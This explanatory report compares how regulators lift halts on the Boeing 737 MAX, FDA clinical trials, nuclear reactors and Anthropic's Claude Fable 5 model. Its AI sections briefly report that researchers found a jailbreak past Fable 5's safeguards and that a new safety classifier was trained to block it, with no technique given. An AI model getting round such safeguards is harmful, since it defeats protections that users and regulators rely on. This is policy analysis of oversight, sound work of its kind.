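# What must be shown before a halted aircraft, drug trial, reactor or AI model may resume

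## What it takes to lift a regulatory halt

A regulatory halt is an order or decision that stops a product, trial, plant or AI model from operating until someone has provided the required evidence or made the required changes. Governments have long halted aircraft, drug trials and nuclear reactors, and have more recently begun to halt AI models. Halts vary greatly in length. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX airliner for twenty months from March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people (FlightGlobal, 2020). The US government applied export controls to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026 and lifted them eighteen days later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

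Those two numbers are a poor measure of how careful each government body was, because the cases were so different. The airliner had crashed twice, while the AI model had harmed nobody, as far as Anthropic's account shows, though researchers had found a way past some of its safeguards. The two also needed very different kinds of repair. A fair comparison has to consider what regulators halt in each field and what they ask for before allowing it to resume.

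### Three regulators and what each one halts

The FAA, which certifies civil aircraft in the United States, can halt an aircraft type, meaning every airplane built to one design. Its Administrator may issue an emergency order that takes effect at once. One such order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), barred US airlines from flying the 737 MAX anywhere and barred everyone from flying it in US territory. Flights without passengers for storage, repair or testing were still possible with a permit. For airplanes already in US service, the order was eventually replaced by an airworthiness directive, a legally binding rule stating what owners must do to an aircraft before it may fly.

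A company or other "sponsor" that wants to test an experimental drug on people first files an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency can halt the trial with a clinical hold, which the FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds (Revised)* (2000) defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already under way. A hold may be complete or partial. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures Clinical Hold* lists examples of grounds for a hold, including animal data too limited to support the planned dose, and a plan to dose every volunteer at once when the drug might provoke an unpredictable acute reaction. To get the hold lifted, the sponsor normally sends a complete response, a submission that addresses every deficiency identified in the FDA's letter.

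The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) deals with one plant at a time. Its staff procedure for troubled shutdowns, *Inspection Manual Chapter 0350* (2023), applies whether the NRC ordered the reactor shut or the owner shut it voluntarily. In either case, the NRC can tie the restart to an order or to a confirmatory action letter, which records what the owner has agreed to do. Its reviewers examine the plant's physical condition and its safety culture, the shared habits by which an organisation puts safety ahead of production, including whether staff feel free to report problems.

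These differences in what is halted partly explain why the required evidence differs. A design flaw is present in every airplane built to that design, so the FAA can judge the correction once and then require it on each airplane. A trial is largely a written plan, so a sponsor can sometimes fix it by rewriting the plan or supplying missing data. A troubled plant has its own equipment, maintenance backlog and managers, so someone has to inspect them on site.

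### How restart differs from first approval

When a regulator approves something for the first time, it works mostly from predictions about what might go wrong, but by the time of a restart something usually has gone wrong, and the owner must explain it. In March 2019 the FAA had only grounds to suspect that the two 737 MAX crashes shared a cause. By the time it lifted the order, in *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), it had determined that they did. It had also identified an unsafe condition that was likely to exist or develop in other airplanes of the same design, which justified a remedy for the whole fleet. The NRC calls this sort of inquiry an extent-of-condition review, in which the owner must establish how far a problem found in one place extends.

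An inquiry into a shutdown tends to widen beyond the fault that prompted it. Under the NRC's procedure, the list of issues to resolve before restart includes any finding that poses a significant enough risk, even if it is unrelated to the original shutdown.

A hold also changes what happens if the FDA does not respond. The FDA has 30 days to review a new trial application, according to NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024). If a trial programme has gone dormant because it has enrolled nobody for two years, the sponsor may file an updated plan and resume after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Under the federal regulation on clinical holds, reproduced in the eCFR (the online edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations), the FDA should answer a sponsor's complete response to a hold within 30 days. Even if the FDA misses that deadline, the sponsor may not proceed until the agency has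 told it that the hold is over.

The party that offers the fix is often the one that missed the flaw. Boeing submitted the new software for the 737 MAX, and Anthropic built the new safeguard for Fable 5. The regulator may have missed the flaw too. Laris, Aratani and Duncan (2020) reported in *FAA lifts ban on Boeing 737 Max after deadly crashes* that several investigations had faulted both Boeing and federal regulators for overlooking fatal problems. An agency in that position is reviewing its own earlier judgement as well as the company's new one. This is the case for independent verification, in which the repair is checked by someone other than the party that made it and, arguably, by people who took no part in the regulator's first decision. The FAA commissioned a board of experts who had not been involved in the aircraft's original certification (FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline*, 2020).

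Restart is easier than first approval in some respects. The sponsor of a held trial has to address only the deficiencies the FDA cited, not reargue its whole case. An aircraft or reactor that has run for some time also has an operating record, which a new one lacks. The difference between restart and first approval is smallest for drug trials, because the FDA can impose a hold before any volunteer has received a dose. Lifting such a hold is very close to a first approval, since the only failure so far is in the application.

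### Four questions to ask of any halt

Four questions make it possible to compare cases from such different fields:

- What did the owner have to show?
- Who checked it?
- Who decided?
- What conditions followed the return?

An account of what the owner had to show should cover both the cause of the failure and the corrective action, which is the change made to remove that cause, because even a convincing repair is worth little if it fixes the wrong fault. It also matters whether the owner showed that the repair worked or only that it had been made, since an inspector can confirm that new software is installed without learning whether it behaves well in flight.

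Some regulators have the same office check the evidence and decide whether to lift the halt. At the FDA, the official who lifts a hold is usually the director of the division responsible for reviewing the application. The NRC partly separates the two tasks. A panel of its staff verifies the corrective actions and recommends for or against restart in writing. The Regional Administrator then normally makes the decision, with the agreement of two senior officials at headquarters. The arrangement for Fable 5 was less settled. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, the Department of Commerce issued the export control directive, and a testing centre inside the same department tested the repaired safeguards. The centre was independent of Anthropic, but that does not establish that it was independent of the people who had imposed the halt.

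Conditions that apply after operation resumes let a decision-maker lift a halt while some doubt remains, then check whether the doubt was justified. The NRC's panel usually keeps monitoring a restarted plant for one or two quarters, or longer if it sees reason to. The FAA chose to inspect newly built 737 MAX airplanes individually before certifying them. Anthropic promised the government, among other things, early access to future models for testing. The NRC's extra oversight checks whether the original repair has lasted, whereas Anthropic's promise mostly concerns models that did not yet exist.

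### Three kinds of exit condition

An exit condition is whatever must be shown or done for a halt to end. Regulators generally frame it as a fixed list of actions, a standard to meet, or a requirement to satisfy the decision-maker.

The 737 MAX directive, for example, set a fixed list of requirements. It required new flight-control software, a cockpit alert for disagreement between two sensors, revised flight procedures and rerouted wiring. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* adds a sensor test and a readiness flight for each airplane. With a fixed list, an airline knows when it has finished, and an inspector can confirm it. The hard part is drafting the list, because if the regulator has misunderstood the cause, an owner can complete every item and still return a dangerous machine to service.

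A standard describes the result and leaves the owner some choice of means. For example, when the FAA lifted the grounding order, it expected the home authorities of foreign-registered airplanes to require either the new design or an alternative with "at least an equivalent level of safety". Someone then has to argue that the alternative meets that standard, and someone else has to judge the argument.

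In several industries, owners make that argument in a safety case. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define this roughly as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. In a sketch for an imaginary AI system, Buhl and colleagues set the objective as a yearly probability below one in ten million of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Such a figure makes the standard clear, but it may still be hard to show that a system meets it. They acknowledge that critics think safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on whether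 safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

The loosest exit condition requires only that the decision-maker be satisfied. Under the FAA's 2019 order, the 737 MAX would stay grounded until the Administrator determined that the prohibitions were "no longer necessary to address an emergency". The FAA named no test or repair. On the first day of a halt this is probably the only honest way to write the condition, since nobody can list the repairs for a fault that nobody has found. But if the condition never becomes more specific, the owner cannot tell what would be enough, and outsiders cannot tell afterwards whether the owner met the standard or the regulator relaxed it. The Fable 5 halt began with even less information. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of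 its national security concern.

In practice, regulators mix the three kinds. The 737 MAX halt was at first to last until the Administrator was satisfied, but the final conditions for lifting it were a list. Under the FDA's regulation, a trial may resume when the sponsor corrects the cited deficiencies "or otherwise satisfies the agency". The NRC uses a restart checklist, but one ground for adding an item is that the agency lacks assurance that the owner can run the plant without undue risk, so the list itself depends partly on a standard. Completing the checklist leads only to a recommendation, and an official must still approve the restart.

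### What is halted when the object is an AI model

An AI model such as Claude is built around a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. Developers release successive versions, and a halt on one can leave earlier ones running, as when Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout the Fable 5 halt. Developers can also change the safeguards around a model without changing its weights. Fable 5, for example, shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. An order to halt "the model" could therefore apply to the weights, to one version, or to a particular combination of weights, safeguards and permitted users. Buhl and colleagues propose that a safety case specify all of these, along with the training process, as part of its scope.

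One important outer safeguard is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a model's inputs and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A reported jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail, led to the halt of Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by training a new classifier to block it. Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* noted that the underlying model had not fundamentally changed when it returned. An aircraft engineer might call this a guard over the hazard rather than a redesign. It can be a respectable repair, but it protects only while the guard stays in place and works.

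Jailbreaks also make it hard to write the condition for lifting a halt. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them. If that is right, a regulator that required a model with no jailbreaks would be imposing a permanent ban. If the regulator required only a block on the reported technique, it would learn little about the next one. An intermediate standard would set how serious a remaining jailbreak may be. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic and several other companies had only begun to draft one.

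## The Boeing 737 MAX and its twenty months on the ground

Most of the twenty months the 737 MAX spent on the ground went into deciding which repairs the FAA should require and checking that they worked.

### How one faulty sensor led to two crashes

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. Near a stall, the engines make the pilot's control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing dealt with this through software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It operates when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) gets too high. MCAS tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot has to pull harder on the column, as the regulations require.

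MCAS took the angle of attack from a single sensor, a vane on the side of the fuselage. If that vane gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong. The FAA (2020) explained in a summary of its review that pilots could counter the movement with a thumb switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabilizer further from its current position. After several pushes, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

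Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated a replacement sensor installed on the airplane. Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave crews instructions for responding to such a failure but required no changes to hardware or software. The FAA had some reason to expect this to work, because a different crew had met the same failure on the airplane's previous flight, switched off the stabilizer's motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could do the same.

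On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. This crew also switched off the motor but then found that the hand-operated trim wheel, the backup for moving the stabilizer, was not working, according to the preliminary accident report as summarised in the *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator. The FAA later attributed the high force needed to turn the wheel to a badly misplaced stabilizer combined with excessive speed.

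Both crews had also faced confusing warnings. The false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and corrupted the speed and altitude shown to one pilot. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and correct it in time. Before the MAX could return to service, the FAA therefore required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system.

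### From the grounding order to a list of repairs

China's regulator stopped 737 MAX flights on March 11, the day after the second crash, and EASA followed on March 12. The FAA waited until March 13, when satellite tracking data and physical evidence from the crash site pointed to a link with the Lion Air accident. Canada acted the same day.

Boeing's early work concentrated on when MCAS should activate and reset. As testing went on, the FAA widened the inquiry to the whole Speed Trim System, the stabilizer software of which MCAS is one part. It eventually named seven issues to resolve:

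- reliance on one sensor
- repeated MCAS commands
- the total amount MCAS could move the stabilizer
- the crew's ability to recognise the failure and respond
- a cockpit alert missing from some airplanes
- other computer faults that could drive the stabilizer
- maintenance of the sensors

The computer faults were on the list because Boeing and the FAA had looked beyond the crashes. They found that an extremely unlikely failure inside a flight control computer could also move the stabilizer, and that pilots would have needed to respond promptly. The review also showed that two sets of stabilizer wires ran closer together than a 2007 FAA rule allowed. The airplane should have met that rule when the FAA first certified it.

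The FAA published its proposed directive in August 2020 and lifted the grounding order on November 18. The final version, Airworthiness Directive 2020-24-02, took effect two days later. It covered airplanes that had received their first certificate by the date of the grounding. Boeing had to build the same changes into all later airplanes.

### What airlines had to do to each airplane

The largest item was new software for both flight control computers. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) explains that the software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS and the rest of the Speed Trim System shut down for the remainder of the flight. A light alerts the crew, and the airplane may not depart again until mechanics have repaired it. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees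 to allow for normal differences between the two sides, whereas the readings on the Ethiopian flight differed by almost 60 degrees.

The software also limits what MCAS can do once it activates. It can push the nose down only once for each high-angle event, and it resets only after the angle has fallen well below the threshold. Using the thumb switch no longer resets it. One activation can move the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees, and less at higher speeds. If several genuine events follow one another, the total movement must still leave the pilots enough control using the column alone. If it reaches that limit, the system shuts down.

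To address the rare computer fault, each flight control computer now also checks the other's stabilizer commands and can block them if they differ from its own calculation for a total of one second.

The two-sensor rule has an exception. If the electronics detect a broken circuit in one sensor, MCAS uses the other for the rest of that flight. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, undetected failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because pilots could handle the single activation that might result. The FAA therefore relied on the limit on each activation as well as the comparison between sensors.

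Airlines also had to update the cockpit displays so that every airplane would show an "AOA DISAGREE" message when the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing had meant the message to be standard but had mistakenly tied it to an optional gauge, so it worked only on airplanes whose buyers had chosen the gauge. Nobody noticed the mistake until the 737 MAX was in service.

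Eight emergency checklists, most of them new or revised, went into the flight manual. The one for a runaway stabilizer now requires pilots to memorize the steps for controlling the nose with the column and the speed with the engines. It also explains that slowing down makes the manual wheel easier to turn. The list of equipment that may be broken at departure also became stricter. Airlines could previously dispatch a 737 MAX with only one working flight control computer, but now both must work.

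The wiring change separated the stabilizer's power and control wires, which meant rerouting wires in 12 areas of the airplane. It was meant to prevent a short circuit between these wires, which could have driven the stabilizer continuously. Some commenters could not see how the change would prevent repeated MCAS commands, a similar danger with a different cause that the change was not intended to address.

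The last two items tested individual airplanes. For the sensor test, mechanics used a fixture to hold each vane at a known angle and checked that the reading matched. They also checked the heaters that keep the vanes free of ice. Then, before returning to service, each airplane had to make a readiness flight, which EASA describes as a flight without passengers that provides an additional check. Several commenters, including Air China and the United Arab Emirates regulator, thought Boeing's instructions for that flight were too vague.

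### How simulator training became a requirement

The FAA set pilot training requirements separately from the directive, and it changed its mind about how much training pilots needed. In March 2019 one of its expert panels compared the older 737 with the 737 MAX in simulators, using an early version of the revised software. Pilots flew stalls, steep banks and escapes from windshear, both with MCAS working and after it had failed. The panel found no difference in handling and provisionally concluded that ground training would be enough.

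Boeing then changed the software several times, so the FAA had to evaluate the training again. It worked with the regulators of Canada, Brazil and the European Union, finishing at London Gatwick in September 2020. The airline pilots who took part ranged from very experienced to fairly new. This time the regulators concluded that every 737 MAX pilot needed a session in a full flight simulator as well as ground lessons. In that session, pilots practise an MCAS activation near a stall, a runaway stabilizer that they must correct with the manual wheel, and a takeoff with a falsely high sensor reading.

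The regulators wanted the session, and Boeing itself had proposed it, partly because the airplane had been out of service for more than a year. The session was meant to address pilots' rusty skills as well as MCAS.

### Checking that the repairs worked

Boeing generated most of the evidence, and the FAA mainly checked that work, repeating only a small part of it. Under the normal system, the manufacturer runs the analyses and tests, while the FAA oversees the process, reviews selected data and may repeat any test. The FAA can also delegate some approvals, but for the MCAS changes it made every finding of compliance itself. It reported spending more than 60,000 staff hours, including about 50 hours of its own flight or simulator tests and the analysis of more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's testing.

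The central document was the system safety assessment, which sets out how each part might fail, how that would affect the airplane, and which combinations of failures could be catastrophic. According to EASA's summary of the Indonesian investigators' findings, Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major" during the original certification. This category is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and allowed a less rigorous analysis. For the return, Boeing covered the Speed Trim System and everything connected to it in one assessment, so that FAA engineers could trace a failure from one system to the next without combining separate documents. The FAA concluded that no remaining failure of the system required exceptional skill or immediate action from the pilots, and it found no other single fault that could be catastrophic.

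That conclusion still depended on how ordinary pilots behave, which Boeing's original analysis had gotten wrong. Boeing and the FAA therefore tested four airline crews (eight pilots), three American and one foreign, in an engineering simulator without telling them which actions to take. Boeing drew up seven scenarios with failures that crews would find hard to detect or manage, and the FAA accepted them. The scenarios included a vane breaking off on takeoff and a flight control computer issuing a false stabilizer command. Each crew flew at least four.

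A test with eight pilots can reveal a design that most crews cannot handle, but it is far too small to show how often pilots across the world's airlines would make a mistake. Boeing also chose the scenarios. The later joint evaluation at Gatwick reduced the first problem by including pilots from more countries and with a wider range of experience.

The Ethiopian crash led to separate tests of the manual trim wheel. Engineers measured how much force men and women of different builds could apply to a mock-up of the wheel. FAA pilots then measured the force needed to turn the wheel in flight, with the stabilizer farther out of position than any failure of the new MCAS could leave it. The FAA concluded that turning the wheel did not take exceptional strength, and EASA also found the force acceptable.

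On certification flights, FAA pilots confirmed that they could continue and land safely after MCAS and the Speed Trim System had failed completely. They also tested stalls with and without MCAS. The FAA had to rely on analysis for conditions that were too dangerous to fly, such as a stall at very light weight and low altitude.

The Technical Advisory Board, the experts the FAA had brought in from outside the original certification, reviewed the work of Boeing and the FAA. Its members came from other parts of the FAA, the US Air Force, NASA and the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a federal research centre. The board reviewed documents, ran its own simulator sessions and drew up 11 action items. In one, it asked Boeing for a complete root-cause analysis of an error in an earlier safety analysis. Another concerned the computer fault found during simulator testing. The board tested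 the new monitors in a simulator before accepting them.

According to the FAA, the board was satisfied on every point it had marked as necessary for the return to service. The board was a real second check because its members could ask for more evidence, but it was not fully independent of the FAA, which had set it up and employed some of its members.

Finally, the public could comment on the proposed directive. The FAA received about 230 submissions, most from individuals. They led to only small changes in the final rule, where the FAA corrected and simplified some wording in two checklists and removed an unnecessary note about equipment.

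### Three objections and the FAA's answers

Thirty comments questioned whether two sensors were enough. The British Airline Pilots Association and the families of people killed on Flight 302 were among those who wanted a third. With three sensors, the computer could ignore one that disagreed with the other two and MCAS could keep working, but with only two it cannot determine which is wrong. The FAA replied that MCAS did not need to keep working. A system has to keep working after a single failure only if the airplane cannot fly safely without it, and the 737 MAX could fly and land safely with MCAS switched off.

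This answer is good for MCAS, and EASA's own flight tests supported it. It is weaker for the other systems that depend on the sensors. One bad vane no longer triggers MCAS, but it can still set off a false stall warning and corrupt one pilot's speed and altitude readings. The FAA judged the resulting workload manageable. EASA agreed that the airplane could return, but it also got Boeing to agree to develop a way to make the angle-of-attack data even more reliable. Boeing was to introduce this improvement on a later version, the 737-10, and then fit it to 737 MAX airplanes already in service.

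Several pilots' unions, Ethiopian Airlines Group and the UAE regulator wanted crews to be able to silence the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, when it went off in error, for instance by pulling its circuit breaker. The FAA agreed that this would be desirable and tested the idea with six of its own pilots in 42 simulator cases. All of them managed to pull the breaker, but they were either not properly strapped in or had to take too much attention away from flying. One had to leave his seat. In another case, a pilot pulled the wrong breaker, which stopped the shaking but created new hazards that the crew did not detect. The FAA decided that pulling the breaker was riskier than letting the shaker run.

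A third group of commenters, including the families of the Flight 302 victims and the Turkish regulator, wanted more information. Some asked for the MCAS safety assessment and its fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures could combine into a large one. The FAA refused, saying that Boeing's data were proprietary and that federal law barred it from releasing them. It also feared that manufacturers would share less with their regulator if they expected publication. It argued that the many detailed comments showed that a technical summary of nearly 100 pages had told the public enough.

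The FAA has a point about candour, but the comments show only that outsiders could follow the logic of the design. Those outsiders could not check whether Boeing had left a failure out of its fault trees or given it too low a probability. That made checks by others who had access to the data, such as the foreign regulators, more important.

### Why other regulators decided for themselves

Each country decides whether aircraft on its own register may fly, but before the crashes regulators relied heavily on the authority of the country where the manufacturer was based. When EASA first approved the 737 MAX, it concentrated on the features flagged to it as new or difficult. According to EASA, MCAS was not adequately presented as either new or critical.

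The FAA commissioned an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine the original certification. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, led 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China, Canada, Indonesia and the European Union. The team found that MCAS had not been evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. EASA similarly concluded from its own investigation that weaknesses in Boeing's safety assessments and in how Boeing had checked its assumptions about pilots had together hidden the danger of relying on one sensor.

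In April 2019 EASA told the FAA that it would review the MCAS repairs and also look for similar weaknesses elsewhere in the flight controls. Its own pilots flew tests in the simulator and in the air, and it audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer. Its review was not entirely independent, because the pandemic restricted access to Boeing's engineering simulator and EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests for one failure case.

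When EASA allowed the 737 MAX back in January 2021, its conditions closely matched the FAA's list: the software, alert, wiring, checklists, sensor test, readiness flight and simulator training. But it disagreed with the FAA on several points. EASA's simulator sessions had confirmed that the original checklist for unreliable airspeed gave crews too much to do, and the revised European version allowed them to pull the stick shaker's circuit breaker. Both regulators had seen the same data from Boeing, but the FAA gave more weight to the hazards of reaching for the breaker, while EASA gave more weight to the workload of flying with a false alarm. Canada also gave its crews a procedure for silencing the stick shaker.

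EASA also banned the 737 MAX from a category of approach that requires especially precise navigation. Boeing had not run suitable tests of how sensor failures would affect those approaches, and EASA's own simulator results did not fully meet its safety objective. EASA also restricted how low pilots may use the autopilot. Boeing had calculated the minimum height by assuming that a pilot would notice a malfunction in half a second. EASA did not think the evidence justified this and used one second.

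These restrictions let EASA approve the return before it had settled every question. On matters that it did not consider an immediate danger, it accepted Boeing's promises to complete a full study, within 12 months, of how pilots use the 737 MAX's warning system, and to improve its methods of safety assessment in time for the 737-10. EASA had found that the problems in how Boeing developed MCAS "were not an isolated case". When EASA's pilots flew some of Boeing's failure scenarios, the results did not always match those that Boeing had recorded. EASA found no unsafe condition in these re-evaluations, so it let the airplane return before Boeing had reformed its methods. That decision is defensible, but it meant trusting a company whose methods EASA had just criticised to improve them while the airplane carried passengers.

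China's regulator was the first to ground the 737 MAX and let it return later than the FAA, EASA and Canada did. The FAA accepts that countries may decide differently, since their airlines, pilots and rules differ. For an airline with international routes, American approval was of limited use until the countries it flew to had also agreed.

### An electrical fault outside the review

Within months of the return, Boeing found that some 737 MAX airplanes had poor electrical grounding, the connection that gives stray current a safe path through the airframe. Airlines had to take the affected airplanes out of service for repair. The fault came from how Boeing had built those airplanes and was unrelated to MCAS. Boeing found it after one of the most intensive reviews any airliner had received.

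The FAA reviewed whether Boeing's modified design was safe. The safety assessment, simulator sessions and certification flights all tested that design, but they could not show whether the factory had made every electrical connection properly. The FAA also limited the directive to the danger that had prompted it. When commenters asked for changes to the overspeed warning or the automatic throttle, the FAA replied that these were unrelated to the unsafe condition.

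Only a few of the required steps checked individual airplanes: verification that the new software was correctly installed, the sensor test and the readiness flight. An airplane with a weak ground connection could pass all of them if the connection caused no trouble that day. EASA's wider review would probably not have found the fault either, because it examined other wiring to see whether the design kept the wires far enough apart.

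A review of production would have meant sampling finished airplanes and auditing the factory's records and inspections. Nothing about the two crashes gave regulators a reason to do this, and a halt that lasts until every part of a manufacturer's work has been examined might never end. But the drawback of leaving production out became clearer in 2024, when a door-plug panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight and the FAA grounded part of the fleet again.

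## How a drug sponsor gets a clinical hold lifted

When the FDA imposes a clinical hold, it has 30 days to explain in writing what is wrong with the trial. It also has 30 days to answer a complete response from the sponsor. Section 312.42 of the regulations in the eCFR sets both deadlines. By comparison, the FAA took about seventeen months to publish its proposed list of repairs for the 737 MAX.

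### Grounds for a hold

Sponsors usually test a new drug in three phases. Phase 1 is mainly a test of safety in a small number of people, while Phases 2 and 3 test whether the drug works. The FDA may hold a Phase 1 trial if it finds that:

- participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury
- the investigators running the trial are not qualified to do so
- the brochure that describes the drug to those investigators is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete
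- the application contains too little information to assess the risks
- a trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women who could have children, because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring

The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples of these grounds, including a potentially hazardous impurity, a product that will not stay chemically stable throughout testing, and a trial plan whose safety checks do not cover harms the drug has already caused.

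The FDA can also put a Phase 2 or 3 trial on hold if its plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". Some commenters on the draft rule thought the FDA should not stop a trial over its scientific merits, while another wanted the same test applied to Phase 1. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, its 1987 explanation of the final rule, the FDA replied that a trial that cannot answer its question exposes people to risk without producing useful results. It left the design of Phase 1 trials to sponsors to avoid obstructing early research, and accepted that a few poor trials might go ahead as a result.

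The FDA can also hold a trial for reasons that have little to do with danger, for example if the trial lacks adequate controls and is drawing patients away from a better-designed one or using up a scarce drug.

A full hold stops every trial under the sponsor's application. A partial hold stops only some of them, or part of one. The FDA can also use a partial hold to block new trials while current ones continue. When the FDA holds a trial already under way, the sponsor may not give the drug to new participants. Existing participants should stop taking it unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety.

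### The letter that lists the deficiencies

Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold. The FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* (2000) reports that discussion can resolve most potential holds, particularly those over inadequate monitoring of patients. A count of holds therefore leaves out many trials that the FDA would have stopped if the sponsor had refused to change them.

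If discussion fails, the FDA can impose the hold by telephone. It must identify the affected trials and briefly explain the reason for the hold, then send the full written explanation within 30 days. The draft rule had allowed 15 days, but the FDA decided that might not be enough time to write a complete explanation.

Two FDA centres handle most clinical holds, and each has its own staff procedure. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) covers most conventional drugs, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) covers products such as vaccines and gene therapies. Both procedures go further than the regulation, which requires only an explanation of the basis for the hold. CDER's procedure, *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), also requires the hold letter to set out the steps the sponsor must take. Reviewers may add other comments but must mark them as separate, so that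 the sponsor can tell which problems are blocking the trial.

The FAA's first order on the 737 MAX named no repair, and Anthropic complained that the letter halting Fable 5 gave no specifics. The FDA, by contrast, must give a drug sponsor at least a brief reason on the first day of a hold, but its full letter could take longer to arrive than the eighteen days the Fable 5 halt lasted.

### What makes a response complete

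The sponsor replies with a complete response, which it should send separately and label as a complete response in large bold letters. The response should address only the issues behind the hold. The sponsor should answer any other FDA comments in another document.

At CDER, a response can be complete without resolving the deficiencies it addresses. Suppose reviewers think the animal data do not support the planned dose. The sponsor could address this deficiency by lowering the dose or submitting another animal study. If the reviewers still think the data do not support the dose after reading the new study, the response is complete, but the hold continues.

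The FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2023), the CBER procedure, defines a complete response as one adequate for deciding whether to lift the hold. This seems to give CBER more discretion. Its staff must judge whether they have enough evidence to decide, so a sponsor that has replied to every item might still fall short.

A sponsor can also send a partial response and tell the FDA that more data will follow. This does not start the FDA's 30 days, and neither does a response that reviewers find incomplete. CDER's staff have 14 days to tell a sponsor that its response is incomplete, while CBER's have 30.

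A response can lead to four results:

| Result | What it means for the trial |
|---|---|
| Hold removed | The trial may proceed |
| Full hold changed to partial | Work may proceed within restrictions set by the FDA |
| Hold continued | The response leaves a deficiency unresolved or reveals a new one, so the trial stays stopped |
| Response judged incomplete | The FDA does not yet decide on the hold, and its 30 days do not begin |

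A sponsor can answer every point in the letter and still fail to get the hold lifted, because its response may reveal a new deficiency. In the dosing example, the new animal study might show that the dose is safe for the liver but damages the kidneys, which would give the FDA another reason to keep the trial stopped.

The sponsor cannot treat the first letter as a promise that the FDA will ask for nothing else. A rule that made reviewers ignore a newly discovered danger because that letter omitted it would be hard to defend. Neither centre's procedure settles whether reviewers may add a problem they could have spotted the first time. A sponsor would have good reason to object to such an addition, since it might have fixed both problems at once.

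### What the 30-day deadline does

Congress wrote the 30-day limit into law in 1997. The FDA set a target of answering at least 75 percent of complete responses on time in fiscal year 1998, and 90 percent from 1999 to 2002. It measured its performance only on commercial applications, whose sponsors usually intend to sell the drug.

The review can take longer than 30 days. If the sponsor sends more information during the review, the division may read it in the time left or start a new 30-day period. If reviewers expect to miss the deadline, staff must telephone the sponsor to discuss the review's progress, but the trial remains stopped.

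The deadline still helps a sponsor because the FDA must give a written decision with reasons. If the agency is unsure about a trial, it can refuse the request and explain its remaining concerns, but it cannot leave the request unanswered. The FAA faced no comparable deadline for the 737 MAX. The FDA's deadline does not limit the length of the hold, since a sponsor may need months to prepare its response and may have to send more than one.

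### Who lifts the hold, and how a sponsor can object

At CDER, only a division director or acting division director may impose, continue or lift a hold. Reviewers in each specialty first recommend a decision. A team leader who disagrees with them files a separate memo, and the director weighs the different views. At CBER, the director of the division reviewing the clinical trial makes the final decision.

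CDER's procedure bars its directors from further delegating the power to lift a hold, although the regulation allows it. The FDA originally proposed that only the division director could lift a hold, but commenters asked for more flexibility, and the final rule allowed the director to name someone else. The procedure gives no reason for being stricter, but the likely benefit is that one identifiable official must consider the whole case, including any dissent, and sign the decision.

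The arrangement includes little independent verification, since the regulation does not require anyone outside the division to check the sponsor's evidence.

A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider. It takes administrative complaints, such as those about a late reply or trouble arranging a meeting, first to the reviewing division and then to an ombudsman. For a scientific dispute, it talks to the officials reviewing the trial and can request a meeting with them and their managers. The sponsor may bring its own consultants and suggest outside experts for the FDA to invite, but the FDA decides whether to invite them. The FDA may also send a major scientific policy question to one of its standing advisory committees.

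Some commenters in the 1980s wanted sponsors to have much more protection against holds. One proposed that a hold should not take effect until the sponsor had used up every appeal, including a formal hearing, unless participants' safety or rights were at stake. The FDA refused because its reviewers have only 30 days to assess a new trial and sponsors can change a trial already under way without advance notice. It had also tried a formal appeals process for more than a year, and companies had rarely used it successfully.

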